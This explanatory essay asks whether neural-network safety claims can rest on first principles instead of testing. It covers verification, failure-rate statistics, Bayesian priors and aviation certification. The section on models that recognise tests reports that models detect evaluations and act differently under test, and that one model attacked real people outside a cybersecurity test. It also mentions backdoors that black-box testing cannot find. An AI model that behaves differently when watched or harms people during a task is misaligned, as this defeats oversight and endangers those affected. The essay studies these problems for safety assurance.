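# Whether neural-network safety claims can be grounded in first principles rather than testing

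## What a first-principles safety claim is

A safety claim is a statement that a device will not cause a certain harm, or will cause it only very rarely. It is a first-principles claim if engineers derive it from established laws or mathematics and the device's known structure, rather than from a record of trials. Most safety arguments combine derivation and trials. Bridge designers, for example, use the strength of steel and the layout of the beams to calculate whether a bridge will stand, then test a few things to check the calculation.

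Developers have mostly assessed neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence, by running them on many inputs and observing what happens. Whether anyone can instead establish a network's safety from first principles, as a bridge designer does for a bridge, is disputed, and the question needs some definitions before it makes sense.

### A network of three neurons

A neural network is a function: numbers go in and numbers come out. A neuron is one small step of the calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, adds up the results together with a constant, and usually then applies a simple bend called an activation function. One very popular bend, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts with about the smallest example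 possible, max(0, 2x + 1): double the input, add one, and output zero if the result is negative. Now put beside it a second neuron that computes max(0, x), and let a third take the first result and subtract three times the second. The whole network is

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) − 3 · max(0, x)

| Input x | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
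| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The output rises to a peak of 1 at x = 0, then falls. No single neuron produces this peak; it comes from combining all three. The network's weights are the numbers 2, 1 and −3, along with the ones and zeros that the formula leaves out. (Strictly, the added constants are "biases", but "weights" nearly always refers to both.) A large language model has billions of weights, and its neurons are arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs feeding into the next.

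Nobody types these numbers in. Training finds them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into it: an architecture, which is the pattern of neurons with the weights still open; a dataset of example inputs and desired outputs; an objective, which scores how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones; and an update rule. The usual rule is

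θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the error score, ∇L for the slope of that score with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. In words: work out which way to nudge each weight to make the error smaller, and nudge it that way.

Suppose the last weight in the small network is −2 instead of −3, and a training example pairs the input 0.5 with the desired output 0.5. The first two neurons give 2 and 0.5, so the network outputs 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is too high by 0.5. If the objective is the squared error, its slope with respect to that weight is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With a step size of 1, the weight moves from −2 to −2.5, and the output drops to 0.75. The next two steps move the weight to −2.75 and −2.875, and further steps bring it closer to −3. Real training applies the same principle to all the weights at once, over an enormous number of examples.

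Once training stops, a neural network is a fixed function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) assumes that training has finished and examines that function. A safety argument could also start from the training process, which leads to a quite different theory.

### Assurance, claims and specifications

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines an assured system as one where there are good reasons to believe that certain harmful behaviours will not occur, or will occur only at a very low, quantified rate. Assurance is the work of justifying that belief, which is different from improving the system. A developer can halve a model's error rate and still have no justified bound on how often the model will fail next year.

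A safety claim, the statement this work supports, has to specify an event, the conditions under which it might happen, and a bound on how often it does. "This model is safe" includes none of these. The conditions are usually given as an operational domain, the stated set of circumstances in which a component is meant to work, such as dry roads in daylight.

A specification is a precise statement of what a component must and must not do. Albarghouthi writes specifications in two parts, a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. One of his examples is a network that advises an aircraft how to steer when another comes near. It scores each possible action, and the system takes the action with the lowest score. The precondition is that the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, while the network's own aircraft is fast. The postcondition is that the score for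 "do nothing" stays below 1,500. This specification is far from a complete definition of good steering. In 1949, Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials was correct, and mathematics already defined what a factorial is. No such definition exists for recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, so Albarghouthi calls a proof of full correctness unrealistic for such tasks and aims instead to prove particular properties that people can write down.

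A specification covers one component, and that component can meet it while the larger system still causes harm. Suppose the output of the three-neuron network sets the current in a heating coil, in amperes, and the wiring overheats above 1 ampere. Proving that the network's output never exceeds 1 isn't enough to show that the system's wiring never overheats. Engineers must also know that the power supply delivers the current the network sets, that the wire has the rating on its label, and that nobody has wrapped it in insulation. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the work of showing that a system is safe into separate tasks. Engineers first validate the system's requirements against its hazards. They then show that the specifications meet the requirements, that the implementation meets the specifications, and that any part of the implementation not derived from the requirements does no unacceptable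 harm. A theorem about a network helps mainly with showing that the implementation meets the specifications.

A system can fail even when its components meet their requirements. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated these signals as touchdown, as specified, and shut the engines down, causing the spacecraft to crash. Both the legs and the software had met their requirements. A system can also stay safe when a component fails, as when a faulty train stops on the track. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on this second possibility. They argue that, with the right architecture, a whole system can have strong assurance with only weak assumptions about the AI inside it.

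### Law, structure and a statement of what is safe

An argument from first principles needs a law or theorem that holds without exception under stated conditions, a known structure that the law or theorem applies to, and a statement of what counts as safe. Without that statement, even a solid result has no bearing on harm.

The heating coil is a small example of all of this. The statement of safety is that the output never exceeds 1, the structure is the formula with its weights, and the law is ordinary arithmetic. The argument goes by cases. For x below −0.5, both of the first two neurons output zero, so the network outputs zero. Between −0.5 and 0, only the first is active, and the output is 2x + 1, which is at most 1. From 0 upwards, the output is (2x + 1) − 3x = 1 − x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every number, so the proof doesn't require running the network. The regime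 still matters, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers round. A safety claim about the program on the chip also requires showing that rounding cannot push the output over the limit.

Nuclear warheads are the best-known physical case. In modern American designs the nuclear material and the explosive around it sit together permanently, so safety depends on keeping electrical energy away from the parts that set off the explosive. Weaver describes the method in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Designers enclose those parts in conducting barriers that keep electromagnetic energy out, and the only way through is a switch that opens for one complex signal, which is extremely unlikely to arise by accident. Because a fierce enough fire will destroy any barrier, designers also include a "weak link", a part the weapon needs in order to detonate. It contains a material that melts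 well below the temperature at which the barriers and the switch fail, so a fire disables the weapon before it destroys them. The argument does not require predicting the accident. It rests on inherent characteristics of materials, such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength, which Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, calls "first principles of physics and chemistry". Melting points alone are not enough, since heat must also reach the weak link in time, and that depends on where the designers put it. Leveson credits the record of these devices partly to their simplicity, since they are mechanical and their designers kept software out.

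For a neural network, it is hard to say what "known" means. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than hidden information. Bloomfield and Rushby call the same systems opaque and consider it infeasible at present to understand them as well as assurance requires. Both can be right, because having every number is different from knowing why the numbers produce the behaviour they do. The numbers are enough to explain a network of three neurons in a few lines of algebra, but not one with billions. Nor can a designer explain the weights, because the learning algorithm set them. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that such a model cannot meet the aviation software standard's demand to trace code back to requirements.

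### Worst cases, averages and failure rates

"The output never exceeds 1" is a worst-case claim: it covers every input in a set, and one exception refutes it. An average-case claim concerns the mean over a distribution of inputs, that is, over a stated account of how often each input turns up. For a network f and a safety property P, the two look like this:

- worst case: for every x in the set S, f(x) satisfies P;
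- average case: if x comes from the distribution D, the probability that f(x) violates P is at most ε.

Suppose the wiring can stand only 0.9 amperes. The worst-case claim is then false, since the network outputs 1 at x = 0. The output exceeds 0.9 whenever x lies between −0.05 and 0.1. If inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the network breaks the limit 7.5 per cent of the time. But if the inputs in actual use cluster between 0 and 0.1, it breaks the limit practically every time, with the same weights. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. An average-case claim is not guaranteed to hold under such a shift unless the claim's own distribution already allows for the change. A worst-case claim still holds however the inputs are redistributed within its set, but it does not cover inputs outside that set.

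The 7.5 per cent figure was calculated from the weights and the assumed distribution, without any trials. Average-case claims can therefore come from first principles too, and whether a claim covers the worst case or the average is a separate question from whether it is derived or tested. Physics often works with averages, and Simon and colleagues expect a mature theory of training to do the same. The research they review favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

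Safety engineers usually want a failure rate. The best-known one, from civil aviation, is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby trace it to a rule that such failures should not be expected during the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. Those aircraft make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a rate of roughly one per billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes another way to reach this figure, which starts with less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together and divides that equally among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could cause one. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous running, far longer than anyone can wait to check.

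The unit of a failure probability matters as much as the number. Weaver recounts that in the 1960s American agencies quoted probabilities of accidental nuclear detonation without making clear whether they meant one weapon or all of them, a year or a lifetime. A 1968 standard settled the units, and the current requirement in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) keeps the same form, allowing a probability of at most one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident. For a neural network, an hourly limit can translate into a very strict limit per output. If the network produces ten outputs a second and any wrong one could be catastrophic, a limit of one failure in a billion hours allows about three wrong outputs in a hundred trillion.

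Warhead designers get from melting points to one in a billion by multiplying the failure probabilities of three safety subsystems, each one in a thousand. This requires the failures to be independent, which Weaver warns is harder to ensure as a design grows more complex. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, acknowledges that no standard test programme can prove the numbers, so the laboratory *asserts* them based on design from first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. The order in which the parts fail follows from physics, but the probability depends heavily on the judgment that the subsystems are independent. A fair comparison should hold neural networks to that same standard, rather than require the whole safety claim to follow from physics.

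### The candidate foundations

The question is whether an argument of this form can support a strong enough claim about a trained network to help show that the system around it is safe. If it can, the next question is which laws, known structure and statement of safety it would use. Researchers have proposed several foundations for such an argument.

Verification programs can prove that a network's outputs stay within limits for every input in some region, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. Learning theory provides generalization bounds, which are theorems that put an upper limit on a model's average error on new data from the same source as its training data. Mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineers the computation inside a trained network, and could allow compact proofs, which use an understanding of the mechanism to avoid checking every input.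 Mechanistic estimation uses the weights to calculate a property of the outputs, such as the frequency of a rare failure, without running the network on sampled inputs. Simon and colleagues see a physics-like theory emerging, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict the course and results of training, and they include rigorous foundations for AI safety work among its goals. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards, which are simpler, separately assured components that check or limit what a network's output can cause. The safety argument then depends more on a specification and the guard than on the weights.

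## How much testing alone can establish

Suppose a device fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, each failure independent of the others. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), where e is about 2.718. Testers who have watched n clean hours can ask which failure rates would make such a record surprising. The usual threshold for surprise is 5 per cent, so they solve

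e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. At any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty such systems would have passed the test. Lowering the bound to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 342 years, and a single failure in that time would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

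Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same conclusion by asking how likely the device is to survive another n hours after n hours without failure. With no other evidence, the chance is about one half. In a simple model that treats every failure rate as equally plausible before the test, the chance of surviving m more hours is n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n. On this basis they put the test needed for a failure rate of one in a billion per hour at about a billion hours. That is a weaker standard of proof, since a billion hours without failure give only 63 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one in a billion.

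Cars are closer to the limit of what testing can establish. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars, roughly a tenth of the present American rate. By the same rule, testing would have to cover 3 billion miles without a death. A thousand cars driving day and night at 30 miles per hour would need more than eleven years to cover that distance, and their software would have to stay the same throughout.

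Modest claims need far fewer trials. About 3,000 clean trials support a failure probability of at most one in a thousand, and 3 million support one in a million. Whether one in a million is good enough depends on how the system is used. If a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, that bound still allows up to 100 bad ones.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/n rule assumes that each test is a random draw from future use. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this holds only if testers sample cases from the real pattern of use, reproduce the real environment and judge every outcome correctly. Testers must also argue that the future will resemble the past, which means examining the software and hardware for anything that changes with time, such as data building up in memory. So even a purely statistical argument requires some knowledge of how the system works.

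Outcomes can be hard to judge. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, deciding whether the braking was necessary means reconstructing what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on a model of the other drivers. Salako and Muhammad also find that records which don't distinguish false alarms from missed hazards can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

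A safe record can be weaker evidence once conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers how much a car's record of driving safely in one city through the winter counts as evidence for summer. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for only about 120 summer ones. This calculation assumes that the car itself stays the same. AI developers often retrain their models, which the paper also treats as a change of context but leaves to future work.

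Learned systems are particularly vulnerable to such changes. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training tends to keep the overall error rate low by accepting more mistakes on rare cases. The error rate rises when those cases become common, as when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

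The tests may also depend on one another, as when a car is tested at the same junction a thousand times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if assessors cannot rule out such dependence and start with too little confidence in the system, a long enough run of tests without a failure can lower the confidence they can conservatively claim.

### Models that recognise tests

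Current AI models may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, because they can often detect signs that they are being tested and may act on them. This makes them harder to test than a steel beam, which bends the same way in a laboratory as in a bridge.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make these systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

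A model can consider whether it is being tested without undermining the test, as long as it behaves as it would have anyway. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this consistency "evaluation invariance", and there is some evidence against it. Anthropic examined signals inside Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the signals linked treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice the model made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. But cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

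A model's belief that it is being tested could make its behaviour better or worse. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* sets out the more obvious worry, that a model will appear more honest and cooperative under test than it would be in use. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier model attacked real people outside its cybersecurity test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation, and this belief may have made its behaviour worse. The belief can't fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

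The 3/n rule assumes that a model fails at the same rate in testing and in use. That assumption is wrong if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, and clean tests then bound only its failure rate under those conditions. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only 300,000 of 3 million clean tests then carry any information about real use, and the bound weakens from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. Even this weaker bound assumes that the unrecognised tests are a fair sample of real use. If the model recognises every test, the tests put no bound on its failure rate in use.

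More tests of the same kind don't fix this, and cleverer tests aren't guaranteed to either. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant behaviour in a network that no feasible amount of black-box testing (which looks only at inputs and outputs) will find.

### The case for testing

Still, testing doesn't require a theory of how a network works. The 3/n rule applies to networks of any size, provided its assumptions hold.

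Testing can also catch mistakes in a proof's premises. Running the heating coil for an afternoon may well reveal insulation around its wire, which the proof about its network does not cover. Testing can catch a bad specification too. A realistic test of the Mars Polar Lander's legs and software together could have exposed the false touchdown signal.

Testing can reveal some faults in learned systems that nobody would have thought to rule out in a specification. The National Academies describe a program for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Photographs of bears on grass would quickly expose this problem. The National Academies also find that existing proof methods cover only restricted classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so verification still has to rely on testing.

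*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) similarly argues that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, so evidence from operation matters more. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that to establish very high reliability, testers also need other evidence good enough to justify very strong beliefs about the system before the test begins.

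### Conservative Bayesian inference

Regulators can certify aircraft without 342,000 years of testing because they start with prior beliefs about how likely failures are. In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test, and the results then revise it. A detailed prior is hard to justify, so in conservative Bayesian inference the assessor specifies only a few beliefs and works out the worst conclusion consistent with them.

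In the version that Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, developed, the assessor supplies one number, P. This is the probability that the system contains no faults, meaning defects that could make it violate its safety requirements. A system without such faults never fails in this sense, however long it runs. Otherwise it fails with some unknown probability q in each hour. After n clean hours, the chance of m more is

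[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The denominator is the probability of passing the test, and the numerator is the probability of passing it and then surviving the further m hours. Since nobody knows q, the method uses whichever value makes the result smallest. A large q would probably have shown up in the test, and a tiny one would hardly matter afterwards, so the worst value is somewhere in between. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading the doubt over many possible values of q cannot make the result smaller still.

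Take 95 per cent confidence in no faults, 10,000 clean hours of testing, and a wish to run for 100,000 hours more. The worst case is a faulty system that fails about once in 41,000 hours. It would have a 78 per cent chance of passing the test but only a 7 per cent chance of lasting the full 110,000 hours. Putting these into the formula gives

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.069) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.784) ≈ 0.964

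So the chance of 100,000 more clean hours is at least 96.4 per cent. If every failure rate had counted as equally plausible instead, it would be 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The results depend only on the ratio of future hours to tested hours, to a very close approximation:

| Prior confidence in no faults | Worst-case chance of n more clean hours | Worst-case chance of 10n more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
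| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

The chance of surviving without failure depends mostly on the first column, the confidence before testing that the system has no faults. If that confidence is 95 per cent, the chance of surviving any length of time is already at least 95 per cent before anyone runs a test. The hours of failure-free testing mainly limit the damage if that confidence was misplaced, because they make it unlikely that a faulty system would fail almost at once.

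Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this can be applied in stages over an aircraft's life. Ten thousand hours of testing support the first year, when only a few aircraft are flying. A first year without failures then supports a longer period with a larger fleet, and so on. Early passengers bear more risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept as long as the early risk is tolerable. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini regard this as the first scientific explanation of how aviation software certification works. They had not yet measured the priors, but one of their proposals was to ask certifiers how many of a hundred systems that had met a given set of standards would ever fail because of the corresponding kind of fault.

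The number of clean trials needed is sensitive to the prior, even when assessors are careful. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many clean trials would justify 99 per cent confidence that the next 46 would also be clean. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, they needed 4,602. When they kept only three facts about that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, the number rose to 46,861.

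In the one-number version, a single failure invalidates the argument because it proves that the system has faults, so P drops to zero and the worst-case prediction drops with it. Strigini and Povyakalo count this as a strength, because engineers normally respond to such a failure by withdrawing the product and finding the fault. The repaired product then needs a new prior. For a neural network, the repair is often more training, which can change weights throughout the network.

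### What could supply the prior for a network

For conventional software, the prior comes from examining the design and development process. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that an organisation could support this prior by showing either that the same process has already produced a series of similar products with no apparent faults, or that its checks catch nearly all faults and there were few to begin with.

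Neither carries over easily to a trained network. Most networks make observable errors, so the probability of "no faults" in the ordinary sense is zero before testing starts. The National Academies state that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. The claim has to be narrowed to "no faults of a given dangerous kind". For example, a pedestrian detector may miss someone in a single video frame without any harm, but losing a person for a full second within braking distance would be a dangerous fault.

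The mathematics allows this, since Strigini and Povyakalo already define faults by the safety requirements. Confidence that the failure probability is extremely close to zero can also serve almost as well as confidence that it is exactly zero. But assessors lack a reason for such confidence in a neural network. In conventional software, engineers can separate the critical code from the rest and examine it closely. In a network, the weights that produce harmless errors may also produce dangerous ones, so an assessor cannot simply set the harmless errors aside.

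A developer could point to earlier networks from the same training process that have run for years without the dangerous failure. This evidence is probably the easiest to collect, but it is weaker when the new model is larger or does a different job. A proof could give near-certainty about one written property within a stated set of inputs. Generalization bounds or estimates calculated from the weights might support a claim of a low failure rate, if they can be made small enough to matter. Safety evidence has traditionally come from examining the design, but that requires a statement of what each part is for, which training does not produce.

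## The objection that trained weights have no design intent

Engineers who write critical software decide what each part is for before they write it, and they base their safety argument on that design. A trained network's weights have no such design, so a safety argument about the network seems to have no starting point.

### How engineers check ordinary software

Civil aviation has some of the strictest rules for software. Engineers break down what the aircraft must do into requirements for each system, and then down to individual pieces of code. Every piece of code should trace back to a requirement. They then test the software against its requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests run.

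Suppose ordinary software controls the heating coil, and one of its requirements is to keep the current at or below 1 ampere. A line that replaces any larger value with 1 traces back to that requirement. If the tests never run some other line, engineers have to find out whether the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there.

The software's assurance level determines how much of this work the rules require. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

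Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, point out that this process assumes a system designed by humans with good intentions. They also describe a more general set of checks, the Overarching Properties, which a working group developed with NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) so that manufacturers could propose new kinds of evidence. There are three:

- intent: the behaviour that the engineers have defined matches what people want from the product, with nothing missing;
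- correctness: the product does what that definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions;
- innocuity: any part of the product that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

A product that has all three properties counts as safe. Innocuity is one of them because software can meet every requirement and still contain something dangerous. For example, the coil's software might contain a test routine, left in by an engineer, that switches off the smoke alarm. No requirement for the coil mentions the alarm, so the software could still pass every test of its requirements.

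### How a neural network fails each check

To show intent, engineers need a written definition of the behaviour they want. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that much of that definition stays implicit in a network's training. Engineers may require a network to find the runway in a camera image, but they write no lower-level requirements for which edges, colours or markings it should look for, because training determines those details.

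Correctness is harder to show because engineers lose the links between requirements and code. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that people cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, which limits any attempt to trace them to requirements. Cofer (2023) more bluntly calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of slides from the aerospace company Collins. Neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices that anyone could trace. The code of a network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and much the same loop could run a runway detector or a program that recognises cats, because everything specific to either task is in the weights.

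Structural coverage also stops being useful. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. In the three-neuron network, the input 0.5 uses every neuron and gives an output of 0.5, below the 0.9 amperes that the weaker wiring can stand. The network passes this test, which covers all of it, but at x = 0 it still outputs 1 and overheats the wire. In ordinary software, engineers can investigate any line that no test has run. Because a network has no such lines, coverage cannot, as Cofer says, reveal unintended behaviour or missing requirements.

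Innocuity is the hardest of the three properties to argue for. In a report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried to argue that all three hold for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings feed three neural-network subsystems, which estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. A flight management system uses these estimates to steer. The system is at level A because a steering error could be catastrophic.

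For intent and correctness, Paul and colleagues rely heavily on data. They require the training data to include every known non-adversarial variation of the input that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. The engineers who qualify the network must also use data that its developers have not seen. But innocuity concerns parts of the network that no requirement calls for, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot always identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements.

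The safety argument therefore covers failures instead of parts. Engineers list every way the network could contribute to unacceptable harm, then show that a requirement on the network, or on something downstream of it, addresses each one. The list has to include wrong answers to ordinary images that the network did not see in training. Nothing has malfunctioned in such a case, and the network cannot detect the error. The flight management system must therefore announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

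This argument depends on a complete list of failures, and Paul and colleagues admit that completeness is hard to prove for a system in a real environment. Comparing the cameras catches errors that differ between them, but three networks with similar training could all misread the same wet runway in the same way and agree on the wrong answer. The independence of the three estimates would need its own argument, as it does for a warhead's safety subsystems.

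### What aviation regulators accept

In guidance from March 2024, Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, said it will "initially accept only applications" that contain no machine-learning items at levels A or B, the two highest. It applies equivalent limits to air traffic management. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data do not include the desired outputs, EASA accepts only level D. Developers also may not assign a network a lower level than the component that contains it.

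EASA set the limit because operators have little experience with machine learning, and because no accepted way yet exists to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It promised to revisit the limit as experience grows, so the limit doesn't rest on a view that weights nobody wrote can never be safe.

EASA has since proposed more rules but has not announced an end to the exclusion of levels A and B. In June 2026 it released a new version of the guidance for comment. EASA (2026) says it covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and systems with more autonomy, which may operate with no human present. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA lists this proposal and its November 2025 draft specifications on trustworthy AI, but does not mention any change to the exclusion.

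European and American standards bodies are also writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first release in mid-2026 and say it will cover only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A or B. The working group's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft, with publication targeted for 31 December 2026 and supporting documents for mid-2027.

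Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on how developers build a network. The FAA wants more evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs. This concern is reasonable because even a good process, which makes a good network more likely, may produce dangerous weights that then run on the aircraft.

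### Three different objections

"Trained weights have no design intent" can mean that no one authored the weights, that no one can divide them into parts with known functions, or that no one can fully specify the task. People often conflate these claims, but they differ in how much they weaken a first-principles argument. Such an argument needs a law, a known structure and a statement of what is safe, so an objection succeeds only if it shows that one of these is unavailable.

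The absence of an author takes away none of them. The proof that the heating coil's current never exceeds 1 ampere uses the weights without asking where they came from. It even works for a network that is only partly trained. If the last weight is −w, then for inputs above zero the output is

(2x + 1) − wx = 1 + (2 − w)x

This is at most 1 whenever w is at least 2. In the training example, w started at 2 and rose towards 3, so the limit holds at every step, even though nobody chose the later values.

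A similar reply to the objection is that an argument from first principles can start from a physical fact that nobody designed. The weak link in a warhead, for example, depends on a material's melting point.

The comparison is imperfect because designers chose that material for its melting point and put it where the heat would reach it. Every sample also melts at practically the same temperature, so a laboratory measurement applies to the next warhead as well. Training a network again from a different starting point would normally give different weights, which limits what developers can carry over from one network to the next. But once training has stopped, all of a network's weights are on record, and an argument about that network can start from them.

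An author matters mainly because they can explain the design. A programmer can say why a line of code is there, and a reviewer can check that reason instead of trying every input. Without an author, someone else has to explain the network, which is difficult if it has no recognisable parts.

Bloomfield and Rushby emphasise this difficulty most. They describe three strategies for making systems dependable: fault avoidance, which means building the system so that errors don't arise; fault tolerance, which means catching and correcting errors before they cause a failure; and failure management and resilience, which mean limiting the damage and recovering. Conventional safety engineering relies mainly on fault avoidance, which requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this is "currently infeasible" for machine learning, because developers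 arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. They describe proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative.

Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that engineers have faced a similar problem before. Critical systems sometimes contain commercial software or "software of uncertain pedigree", whose origins and design the engineers cannot properly examine. Such software had an author and a design, but that is little help when engineers have access to neither. The methods for using it safely resemble the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for AI.

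Their conclusion is convincing for today's large networks, but it is about understanding, and a proof can sometimes do without much of that. Engineers can restate innocuity without mentioning parts, as the requirement that no input in the operational domain leads to an unacceptable output. If a proof covers every such input, engineers don't need to know what each weight does, because a hidden part could cause harm only if some input triggered it.

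Such a proof might, however, take a great deal of work. The proof for the heating coil covered each combination of active and inactive neurons separately. Two ReLU neurons have at most four combinations, but 300 could have as many as 2 × 10^90. Many of these may never occur, but someone still has to rule them out. A first-principles argument is therefore still possible without recognisable parts, but it takes a lot of work, often far too much. Reverse-engineering a network could reduce that work by finding parts that nobody designed.

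The lack of a specification is worse, because without one there is no statement of what is safe. The runway system must compute the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's. But the network receives only pixels, and no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a runway at an angle of three degrees. Engineers know exactly what they want and still can't write down the correct answer for every possible image. For a chatbot, it's hard even to say what one wants. Studying the weights more closely won't supply the missing statement, so this objection does block a first-principles argument.

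However, the objection blocks the argument only for harms that nobody can specify. Cofer's slides include a Boeing neural network that steers an aircraft away from others. Cofer and two colleagues analysed it with a verification program called Marabou. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction if it is dangerously close (within 2,750 metres), but found that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Recognising that fault didn't require a complete definition of good flying or knowledge of which weights were responsible.

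### Intent in the specification and the data

If the weights contain no statement of intent, engineers can state the intent separately and check the network against it. EASA calls its version of this approach learning assurance. Engineers look for errors in the learning process, rather than in the steps from requirements to code as in ordinary development, and gather evidence that the resulting component meets its requirements, handles new data and withstands disturbances. They must show that the data are correct, complete and representative of the operational domain, and that the network still performs as required when it runs on the aircraft's computers.

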